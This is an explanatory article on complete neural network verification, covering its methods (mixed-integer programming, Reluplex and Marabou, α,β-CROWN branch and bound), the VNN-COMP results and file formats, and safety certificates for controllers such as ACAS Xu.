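# What complete verification can and cannot certify about the behaviour of AI systems

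## What a complete verifier is asked and what it answers

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that applies mathematical proof to trained neural networks. Its most exacting tools, complete verifiers, take a network and a precisely stated property, and either prove that the property holds for every allowed input or return an input that violates it. Researchers have built them in earnest since about 2017 and have compared them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and one property, that small changes to the pixels do not change the label. The method applies equally to other networks, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance network or a model that grants loans, as long as someone can write down what the network must do.

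### A function and a condition

A trained network with fixed weights is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and passes every result through an activation function. In most verification work that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others as they are. Anyone with the weights can compute the output for any single input, but there are far too many inputs to try them all.

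A specification pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must then meet. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

where X is the set of inputs in question and Y the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A certificate is a verifier's result that the specification holds, so that no counterexample exists.

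Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2)$$

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.24h_1 + 0.84h_2 + 0.97h_3 + 0.07$$

The network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it seems to have learned to pick the larger number. Suppose the specification is that, for any two inputs between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger one. Both runs satisfy this, but the specification is false because the network returns 10.853 for (10, 0). It becomes true if both inputs are restricted to between 1 and 10. In that range, the first two units are always on, and the third is on exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂. Two linear formulas therefore describe the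 network completely in that range, and its output is always within 0.07 of the larger input.

### Why robustness became the standard question

For most tasks given to neural networks, the hard part is writing the specification. Bollig's example is a classifier of animal pictures. It is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but no one can write a formula that defines which grids of pixels show a dog, and such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary.

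Norm-ball robustness gets around this. Take an image x₀ with the correct label y, and choose a small radius ε. The network is robust at x₀ if

$$f(x)_y > f(x)_j \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ and every other label } j$$

where f(x)ⱼ is the score that the network gives to label j. The index p fixes how to measure the size of a change. With p = ∞, the usual choice, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a typical ε for small colour photographs is 2/255, or two steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels.

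The formula requires only a picture, its label and a number. It assumes that a nearly identical picture shows the same thing, without defining what that thing is, so a short script can turn any labelled test set into thousands of specifications. The property also addresses a real concern. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel changes the network's classification from red traffic light to green. Liu and colleagues point out that the property is also convenient for people who build verifiers, because with p = ∞ or p = 1 the condition on the inputs consists of linear inequalities.

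Each certificate covers only one image and the small ball of images around it. A new photograph of the same dog, taken from one step to the left, will normally lie outside that ball.

### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A complete verifier must also, given enough time, always determine correctly whether the network satisfies the specification. Liu and colleagues break this down into requirements that the program never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. They separately require termination, which means that the program finishes after a finite number of steps.

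Incomplete verifiers are sound but can fail to prove true properties. They save work by computing a guaranteed bound on the output instead of its exact range. On Bollig's network, with both inputs between 1 and 10, the output never exceeds 10.04. Interval bound propagation, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the least computationally demanding incomplete method, finds the highest value of each unit separately and adds these up to get 19.74. This bound is correct but loose because h₂ peaks at (1, 10) and h₃ at (10, 1), so no input reaches both peaks. If the specification is that the output stays below 11, the method ends in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, although the property is true.

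### Proof, testing and statistics

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs. Its strongest form is an attack, which searches for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients. A counterexample found this way is as conclusive as one found by a verifier, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides, since attacks overestimate a network's robustness and verification underestimates it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) shows how misleading a failed attack can be, using test problems with planted counterexamples and networks trained so that standard attacks would miss them.

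Statistical certification gives up certainty to handle larger models, and it involves two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Like a verifier's certificate, the resulting certificate covers every input within a set distance of the image, but it applies to the voting classifier, and there is a small preset chance (0.1%, say) that unlucky sampling produced a false certificate. Other methods draw the inputs themselves at random. Their guarantee concerns typical draws, so a property that holds for 99.9% of draws can still have counterexamples. That may be good enough against random faults, but it is a weaker defence against someone searching for a counterexample.

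Researchers mostly use statistical methods when proof is infeasible. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) does so for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image and are usually too large for exact tools. The certification work on language models that *BEAVER* (2025) surveys also relies largely on sampling or smoothing.

Training for robustness changes the network but does not verify it. Li and colleagues separate empirical defences, which harden a network against known attacks, from certified training, which adjusts the weights so that a verifier can prove more afterwards. In both cases, somebody still has to run the verifier. Training and verification do depend on each other, because an ordinary network often takes too long to verify or yields bounds too loose to prove anything.

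### Proved, broken or out of time

By definition, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample, but in practice it can also run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, with limits from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to about 20 minutes for an image network with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

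A complete verifier will eventually give an answer, but it may take a very long time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) briefly explains why it must finish. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the verifier has fixed the state of every unit, what remains is a linear problem that it can solve exactly. The number of units is finite, so the number of combinations is too. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers can often finish in practice because they can usually rule out nearly all of these in bulk, but this is not guaranteed for any given problem. The standard collision-avoidance networks have exactly 300 units, and the original checks on them took anywhere from seconds to days, with some never finishing.

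Timeouts also make the published figures less precise. One of the 2026 benchmarks came from 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 checks unresolved. For one of the six networks, it proved robustness on 66.04% of the test images and ran out of time on another 6.58%, so the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

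Of the two definite answers, a counterexample requires less trust than "proved", because one can check it by running the network on it. A "proved" answer can't be checked that way, and verifiers have bugs themselves. SoundnessBench exposed errors in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. At the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues list as a longer-term goal that tools should produce proofs that a separate program can check.

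All this holds for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, but other activation functions weaken it. A sigmoid or tanh unit is a smooth curve, and splitting its range only produces shorter curves, so no amount of splitting yields an exactly linear problem. Tools such as the one in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) split these units anyway and often succeed, but they may go on splitting forever when the output only just meets its limit. Bollig sets out a general language for specifications and proves that an algorithm can decide every statement in it about ReLU networks. For networks with sigmoid and tanh units, whether such an algorithm exists is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, a link that *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) established. That problem is whether any algorithm can decide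 all statements about the real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and exponentials, and Bollig lists it as unresolved.

### Three questions for any certificate

A verification result covers only the inputs in its specification, and these may span a very small range. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns robots that recognise indoor objects while the camera moves. The movements in its specifications are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A network that passes could fairly be labelled "robust to camera motion", but the designer of a moving robot would learn very little from that label.

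Another benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. The property requires only that at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A network could satisfy it and also output boxes for a dozen objects that are not there.

A verifier's answer applies only to the network it examines, which may be just one part of a system. In the safeNLP benchmark, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier then sorts the lists, for instance to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier examines only the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units, so the certificate does not cover the language model. Even a network that the verifier examines in full may differ from the one in use, because computers round their numbers. *No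 Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

### Properties beyond the norm ball

The properties in the following sections differ mainly in how they define X and Y. Safety rules for controllers forbid certain commands when physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft, are within given ranges. Monotonicity requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. For example, a database's estimate of how many records match a query should not fall as the query widens. A typical fairness property requires the same decision for two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity. Monotonicity and fairness are relational properties, meaning that they compare the network's outputs on two or more inputs. The competition's standard file format could not express several runs of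 one network until its 2026 version. Properties with semantic input sets still require the label to stay the same, but they replace the norm ball with a meaningful change, such as a rotation, a change in the weather or a paraphrase. Somebody has to define that change mathematically, which norm-ball robustness avoids.

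## How exact verifiers reach a yes or a no

A complete verifier for ReLU networks looks for a counterexample. It combines the network and the negation of the desired property into one set of constraints, then either finds numbers that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. Three families of methods do this: mixed-integer programming, constraint solving in the style of the 2017 tool Reluplex, and branch and bound over bound propagation. All three try to avoid checking every combination of on and off units.

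### A network with two units

The function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The task is to prove that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 2. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two units. There are four combinations of on and off:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
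| on | off | 0 to 1 | x |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The table proves the property, but nobody could write one out for a network with hundreds of units. Interval bounds take much less computation, but they are too loose here, as they were on Bollig's network. They place h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, and therefore f between −1 and 2. But f could reach 2 only if h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, and no input gives both.

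### Mixed-integer programming

A linear program maximises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, and standard solvers handle large ones well. A ReLU is not linear, but one extra variable that can only be 0 or 1 gets around this. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, take a unit with input z and output h, where z is known to lie between l and u, and write it as

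$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

If a = 1, the inequalities force h = z and z ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is off.

In the example, l and u are −1 and 2 for the first unit and −2 and 1 for the second. The solver maximises h₁ − h₂. It starts by letting a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program with a maximum of 4/3, at x = 1 and a₁ = 2/3. No real input can turn a unit two-thirds on, so the solver branches and solves the program again with a₁ = 0 and with a₁ = 1. In the first case, h₁ = 0, so f is at most 0. In the second, h₁ = x and h₂ is at least x − 1, so f is at most 1. These two bounds prove the property without fixing a₂.

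The solver's running time depends heavily on l and u. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit is stable and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to be robust. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they computed the limits only for the small ball around each test image, and 58 seconds when they computed them for all possible images. The number of cases the solver explored per image rose from about two to about 650.

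### Reluplex and Marabou

The second family comes from SMT solvers, general programs for deciding logical formulas about numbers. The obvious way to use one is to write each ReLU as "either on or off". The solver may then try every case, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as one reason the approach does not scale to large networks.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs, which starts with values that violate some constraints and corrects the violations one by one. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function.

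Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 so that the two units again sum to the network's output. That unit's input must match its output, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, along with x. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting on either unit.

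Repairs can also go on indefinitely, each one breaking something else. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into a case where that unit is on and a case where it is off. Each split narrows the limits on other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units narrowed the limits enough to settle all the rest.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each within two minutes, while none of the others answered more than three, even with four hours per query. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, was quick when it could avoid splitting and otherwise ran out of time. But with tighter limits on neuron values, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding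 the smallest change to an image that alters its classification.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its current default procedure, DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value for its input, and searches for a counterexample by trying to bring this total to zero. When it needs to split, it splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also runs bound propagation in every new case, and can pass the whole problem to Gurobi.

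The families have therefore converged. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) had already described Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound.

### Branch and bound over bound propagation

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, belongs to the third family. It replaces the crude intervals of the first example with straight lines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, enclose the output of an unstable unit between

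$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Any α in this range gives a valid lower line, so the tool is free to choose the one that helps most. For the example, the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second give

$$f(x) \le \tfrac{2}{3}(x + 1) - \alpha(x - 1)$$

With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as high as 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 2/3, the x terms cancel and the bound is 4/3 for every input. This matches the bound from the relaxed linear program without requiring a linear-programming solver. In a real network, the tool works backwards from output to input in this way and tunes thousands of α values by gradient ascent.

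No choice of α brings the bound below 4/3, so the tool has to split. It can choose the second unit:

- If the second unit is off, x is at most 1 and h₂ = 0. Then f = h₁, and h₁ is at most 1.
- If the second unit is on, x is at least 1 and h₂ = x − 1. The first unit must also be on, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Both cases satisfy f ≤ 1, which completes the proof. The second case still depends on the linear formulas. With intervals alone, h₁ could be 2 and h₂ could be 0 for x between 1 and 2, so the upper bound on f would remain 2.

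In this example the split translates directly into a limit on x. In a deeper network, it is a condition on a hidden unit that depends on many inputs at once, and ordinary bound propagation can't use it. Wang and colleagues solve this with a second set of adjustable numbers, β. The case where the second unit is off shows how they work. The first unit's input is now at most 1, so its upper line becomes (x + 1)/2. Over the original range of x, this line still climbs to 3/2. But β(1 − x) is never negative when x ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid in this case. With β = 1/2 the sum is

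$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) = 1$$

Earlier tools got the same effect by running a linear program for every case. The β version runs on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues found it up to 1,000 times faster than those tools on a standard set of image problems.

The tool loops over a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It computes a bound for each case and deletes the case if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit and splits the case in two on that unit. If a case has no unstable units left, it is linear, so the tool can settle it exactly and extract a counterexample if there is one. If the list becomes empty, the property holds. To choose a unit, tools usually make a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound, and some then test the best few candidates.

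### Why unstable neurons drive the cost

Stable units add almost no work, because the solver can replace each one with zero or with its own input. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ. The number of unstable units depends on the property as well as the network. Both units of f are unstable on the range from −1 to 2, but both are stable on the range from 1.5 to 2, where f reduces to the constant 1 without any splitting. A larger set of inputs generally makes more units unstable, which is why robustness gets harder to prove as the radius grows.

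The worst case is rare because one split often settles other units too, and because many cases are decided before every unit has been split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded α,β-CROWN's searches on five image classifiers and found search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases, depending on the network. In at least 96.6% of steps from one case to a narrower one, the bound did not get worse. Their tool therefore splits several units at once and goes back only if it has split too many, which cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

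### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

Cutting planes tighten the relaxed problem so that fewer splits are necessary. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some impossible, fractional solutions violate. One for the example is

$$h_1 - h_2 \le a_1$$

If the first unit is off, the second is too, and both sides are 0. If the first unit is on, the left side is at most 1 and the right side is exactly 1. The earlier fractional solution had h₁ − h₂ = 4/3 and a₁ = 2/3, so the inequality rules it out. Since a₁ is at most 1, the inequality also proves f ≤ 1 without branching.

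Useful cuts are hard to find automatically. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derives the full set of cuts for a single ReLU. There are exponentially many, but a fast routine can find the ones that the current solution violates, and the solver adds only those. On smaller verification problems, this made a leading mixed-integer solver seven times faster. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, within its bound propagation.

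Learned conflicts also save work, by keeping the solver from running into the same conflict again. NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) present in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, gives each unit a true-or-false variable for on or off. When a set of choices leads to a dead end, the tool works out which choices caused it and records a rule against that combination. In the example, no input turns the second unit on and leaves the first one off, so the rule is "the first unit is on or the second is off". From then on, whenever NeuralSAT turns the second unit on, it turns the first one on too without calculating any bounds. In a large network, the same conflict could otherwise turn up in thousands of branches.

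The tool also uses the recorded rules to work out how far to backtrack. If it has made eight nested choices and the fifth caused the trouble, it can undo the last three straight away. Reluplex already did this. NeuralSAT also restarts sometimes, dropping its choices but keeping its rules, to try the units in a better order. Duong and colleagues found that learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark.

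A verifier can sometimes reuse rules from one query in the next, for instance when it checks many radii to find the largest at which an image is robust. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that a rule remains valid if the new query allows no additional inputs and no additional forbidden outputs. Rules learned on a large ball therefore hold on a smaller ball inside it, but not the other way round. Reusing them made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

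### When to split the inputs

A verifier can also split the input range instead of the units. Each split narrows the limits on every unit that depends on that input, so this method suits networks with few inputs and many units. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so halving each input range once gives only 32 boxes. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving each of their ranges would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits the inputs only if there are ten or fewer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the French tool PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and units on larger ReLU networks, while CORA, from Munich, splits both at the same time.

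Splitting inputs has a weakness that the example exposes. Suppose a verifier uses only interval bounds and cuts the range from 1 to 2 into short pieces. On a piece from p to q, the upper bound on f is

$$q - (p - 1) = 1 + (q - p)$$

Splitting the input range into a hundred equal pieces proves that f is at most 1.01, but no number of pieces proves that it is at most 1. Splitting units avoids this problem because it ends in cases where f is exactly linear.

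### How a new property reaches an unchanged solver

Most of these algorithms check only whether an output can cross a threshold. They can still handle a wide range of properties, because the user can build the property into the network.

One way is to add layers that compute the condition. For robustness, the extra layers compute the largest of the other labels' scores minus the correct label's score, and the solver checks whether the result can reach zero. ReLU layers can compute a maximum because max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q, an identity given by Bollig, and they can compute a minimum in a similar way. A maximum expresses "or" and a minimum expresses "and", so extra layers can encode any finite combination of linear conditions on the outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe Agate, a new tool at the 2026 competition that automatically turns each network and its specification into a single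 model. Conditions that multiply two outputs together are not piecewise linear, so they require a solver that can handle other kinds of function.

For a relational property, the user adds a second copy of the network. To check that f never decreases, one copy receives x and the other receives x + d, where d is at least 0, and a final layer subtracts the first result from the second. The solver then looks for a negative output. It must now handle four units instead of two, without any information that the copies are related. Interval bounds place each copy's output between −1 and 2, and so place the difference between −3 and 3. They give the same range even for d = 0, when both copies receive the same input and the true difference is zero.

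### VNN-LIB and its second version

Verifiers read networks in a common file format called ONNX and specifications in another called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, which for the running example would be an input from −1 to 2 that gives an output greater than 1.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four problems with the first version. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different files. It did not precisely define what a query meant, so no one could prove that a solver had answered the right question. It had no way to specify whether numbers were exact reals or the rounded numbers that computers use. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so checking a relational property required first merging two copies of the network into one file. The merged file did not show the solver that the copies were the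 same, and it was no longer the file in use.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced a version with a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of every query. A query file can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside hidden layers. It can also mark one network as equal to another, or as having the same structure with different weights, as when a developer compresses a model. The solver can then reuse the bounds from one network when it analyses the other. Query files must also declare number types. Choosing "real" means accepting that the solver will ignore rounding and that its answer may be wrong for the network as it runs in practice.

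Solvers do not yet fully support the format. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file, but tools used the old version when they encountered something they did not recognise. A tool can also declare that it accepts only queries about a single network. The language itself cannot express some properties, because a query can only test whether suitable inputs exist. For example, it cannot express that every rejected loan applicant could gain approval by changing their savings, since a counterexample would be an applicant for whom all possible changes fail. Users have proposed extensions, including queries about a network's derivatives, which measure how fast its output changes with each input.

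## Safety rules for controllers

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action. Controllers are better suited to exact verification than image classifiers because they often have few inputs and engineers can directly specify which actions would be wrong. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

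### ACAS Xu

The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Five inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance ρ in feet, its direction θ and its heading ψ relative to one's own (both in radians), and the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. The five outputs are scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict" (COC), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

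Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 is that if the intruder is far away and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit:

$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.7,\; v_{own} \ge 1145,\; v_{int} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{COC} \le 1500$$

Property 3 is that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the system does not advise "clear of conflict":

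$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\; \psi \ge 3.10,\; v_{own} \ge 980,\; v_{int} \ge 960 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{COC} > \min_{j \ne COC} y_j$$

Neither property guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. Property 3 excludes one advisory out of five and allows a turn in either direction. It also applies very late, since aircraft that are 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second meet in less than a second. A certificate for property 3 does not cover the same encounter when the aircraft are 10,000 feet apart and a turn could still help.

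The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Some of these took days in 2017. The limit is now 116 seconds per problem, and Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN settled most of them in less than three seconds each on a machine with a graphics processor. A deliberately basic tool, which runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, settled 92.

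Property 1 holds for all 45 networks. Property 3 holds for 42, but the three failures may not be faults. These three networks handle aircraft that will stay vertically separated for a long time, when "clear of conflict" may be the right advice. Katz and colleagues left them out of their check. The formula does not include altitude, so a verifier that applies it to every network will report violations for these three.

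### Physical laws inside the network

Some rules come from physics. To decide how much each power station should generate, grid operators solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow. A network can predict the solution, but the prediction may overload a line or describe a flow of electricity that is physically impossible. In its simplest form, the active power that enters a line from point i towards point j is

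$$p_{ij} = gV_i^2 - V_iV_j\big(g\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) + b\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)$$

where V and θ are the size and phase of the voltage at each end, and g and b are constants of the line. At every point in the grid, generation minus demand must equal the sum of the flows into the connected lines.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines, so the power-flow benchmark puts the physics into the network. The first part of the network is an ordinary ReLU network that turns electricity demand into a predicted solution. Fixed layers after it calculate how far that prediction violates the power balance and each of the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The specification requires the violation to stay below a tolerance for every demand close to a case with a known solution.

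α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems in 2026, proving 62 and finding counterexamples to six. The proofs say little about whether a real grid would be safe, because the designers adjusted the tolerances and the ranges of demand until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample easily. An operator would have to set the tolerance by what the equipment can withstand.

### Safe decisions, unsafe journeys

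Each of these rules applies to a single decision, but a controller makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next.

Suppose a neural network controls a car driving towards a wall at 30 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second every second. The safety rule is to brake fully whenever the wall is within 20 metres. The network holds the car's speed until the wall is 20 metres away and then brakes fully. Every decision obeys the rule, so a verifier would certify the network. But the car needs 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 24 metres per second.

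A better rule would be to brake fully whenever the distance d is no more than v²/16, the stopping distance at speed v. Finding this rule requires combining the controller with a model of how the car moves. Engineers call the system under control the plant, and the controller and plant together form a closed loop.

### Certificates for the whole loop

Let s be the state of the plant, k(s) the controller's action and p the plant model, so that the next state is

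$$s' = p(s, k(s))$$

A safety certificate is a function h that marks some states as safe by giving them a value of zero or less. If g(s) ≤ 0 is the safety constraint, such as not having hit the wall, h must satisfy two conditions at every state:

$$h(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; g(s) \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(s') \le 0$$

Together they mean that every marked state is allowed and that each step from a marked state leads to a marked state. A system that starts in a marked state therefore never leaves the allowed states, so checking one step proves safety for an unlimited time.

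For the car, h = v²/16 − d works with a controller that brakes fully as soon as h reaches zero. The remaining distance and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate, so h stays at zero until the car stops. A controller that decides only at intervals has to brake slightly earlier. The controller that waits until 20 metres to brake fails the second condition, because at 30 metres per second it passes the 56-metre mark without braking and h becomes positive.

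In practice, h is often a neural network too. The designer connects copies of h, the controller and the plant model into one large network, and the verifier looks for a state with

$$h(s) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(g(s) > 0 \;\text{ or }\; h(p(s, k(s))) > 0\big)$$

If no such state exists, h is a valid certificate. The cersyve benchmark applies this test to common control tasks with two to six state variables, covering the entire bounded state space rather than a small ball. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

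A function that is positive everywhere satisfies both conditions, because it marks no state as safe. A user therefore also has to check that the region marked safe contains the states in which the system will start.

Safety alone does not ensure that a controller achieves anything, since a drone that never takes off is safe. A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target state s*. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink at every step:

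$$V(s') \le (1 - \kappa)V(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } V(s) \le c$$

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and c sets the size of the region. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a percent of its starting value within 50 steps. The system also cannot leave the region, because V never rises.

The competition's Lyapunov benchmark concerns a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Each of its 80 problems covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(s) < c₂, around the target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Two other tools found some of the counterexamples but proved nothing, although the network has only 275 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that a method added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 can cut the running time of such proofs by more than half.

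A proof for one ring shows that V shrinks while the drone is in that ring. Showing that the drone settles requires proving the condition for every ring between the outer limit and the target. This gets difficult close to the target, because V approaches zero and leaves almost no margin for loose bounds.

### Following the loop step by step

Without a certificate function, a tool can follow the system forward in time. Starting from a set of initial states, it computes a set containing every action the controller could take, then a set containing every state the plant could reach, and repeats this for each control step. If none of the sets of reachable states contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period covered. But each computed set is slightly too large, and the errors build up, so these tools are sound but not complete.

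*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of such tools. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one of the easiest benchmarks, a cruise control must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that it does, taking 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Nine small networks take turns, depending on the previous advisory. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, with new advice every second. Pilots can follow the same advice with different accelerations, and the result depends on which one they choose:

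| Initial rate of descent (feet per second) | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

The original specification covers every possible sequence of pilot choices, but the tools checked only these two fixed pilot strategies, so "safe" in the table is a weaker result than the specification requires. "Unsafe" does not mean a collision, because the rule covers only vertical distance, and after ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

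The errors build up quickly on harder benchmarks. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the tool CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of initial positions and speeds was one hundredth as wide. No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs look safe, but the sets CORA computes grow too fast for it to prove that they are.

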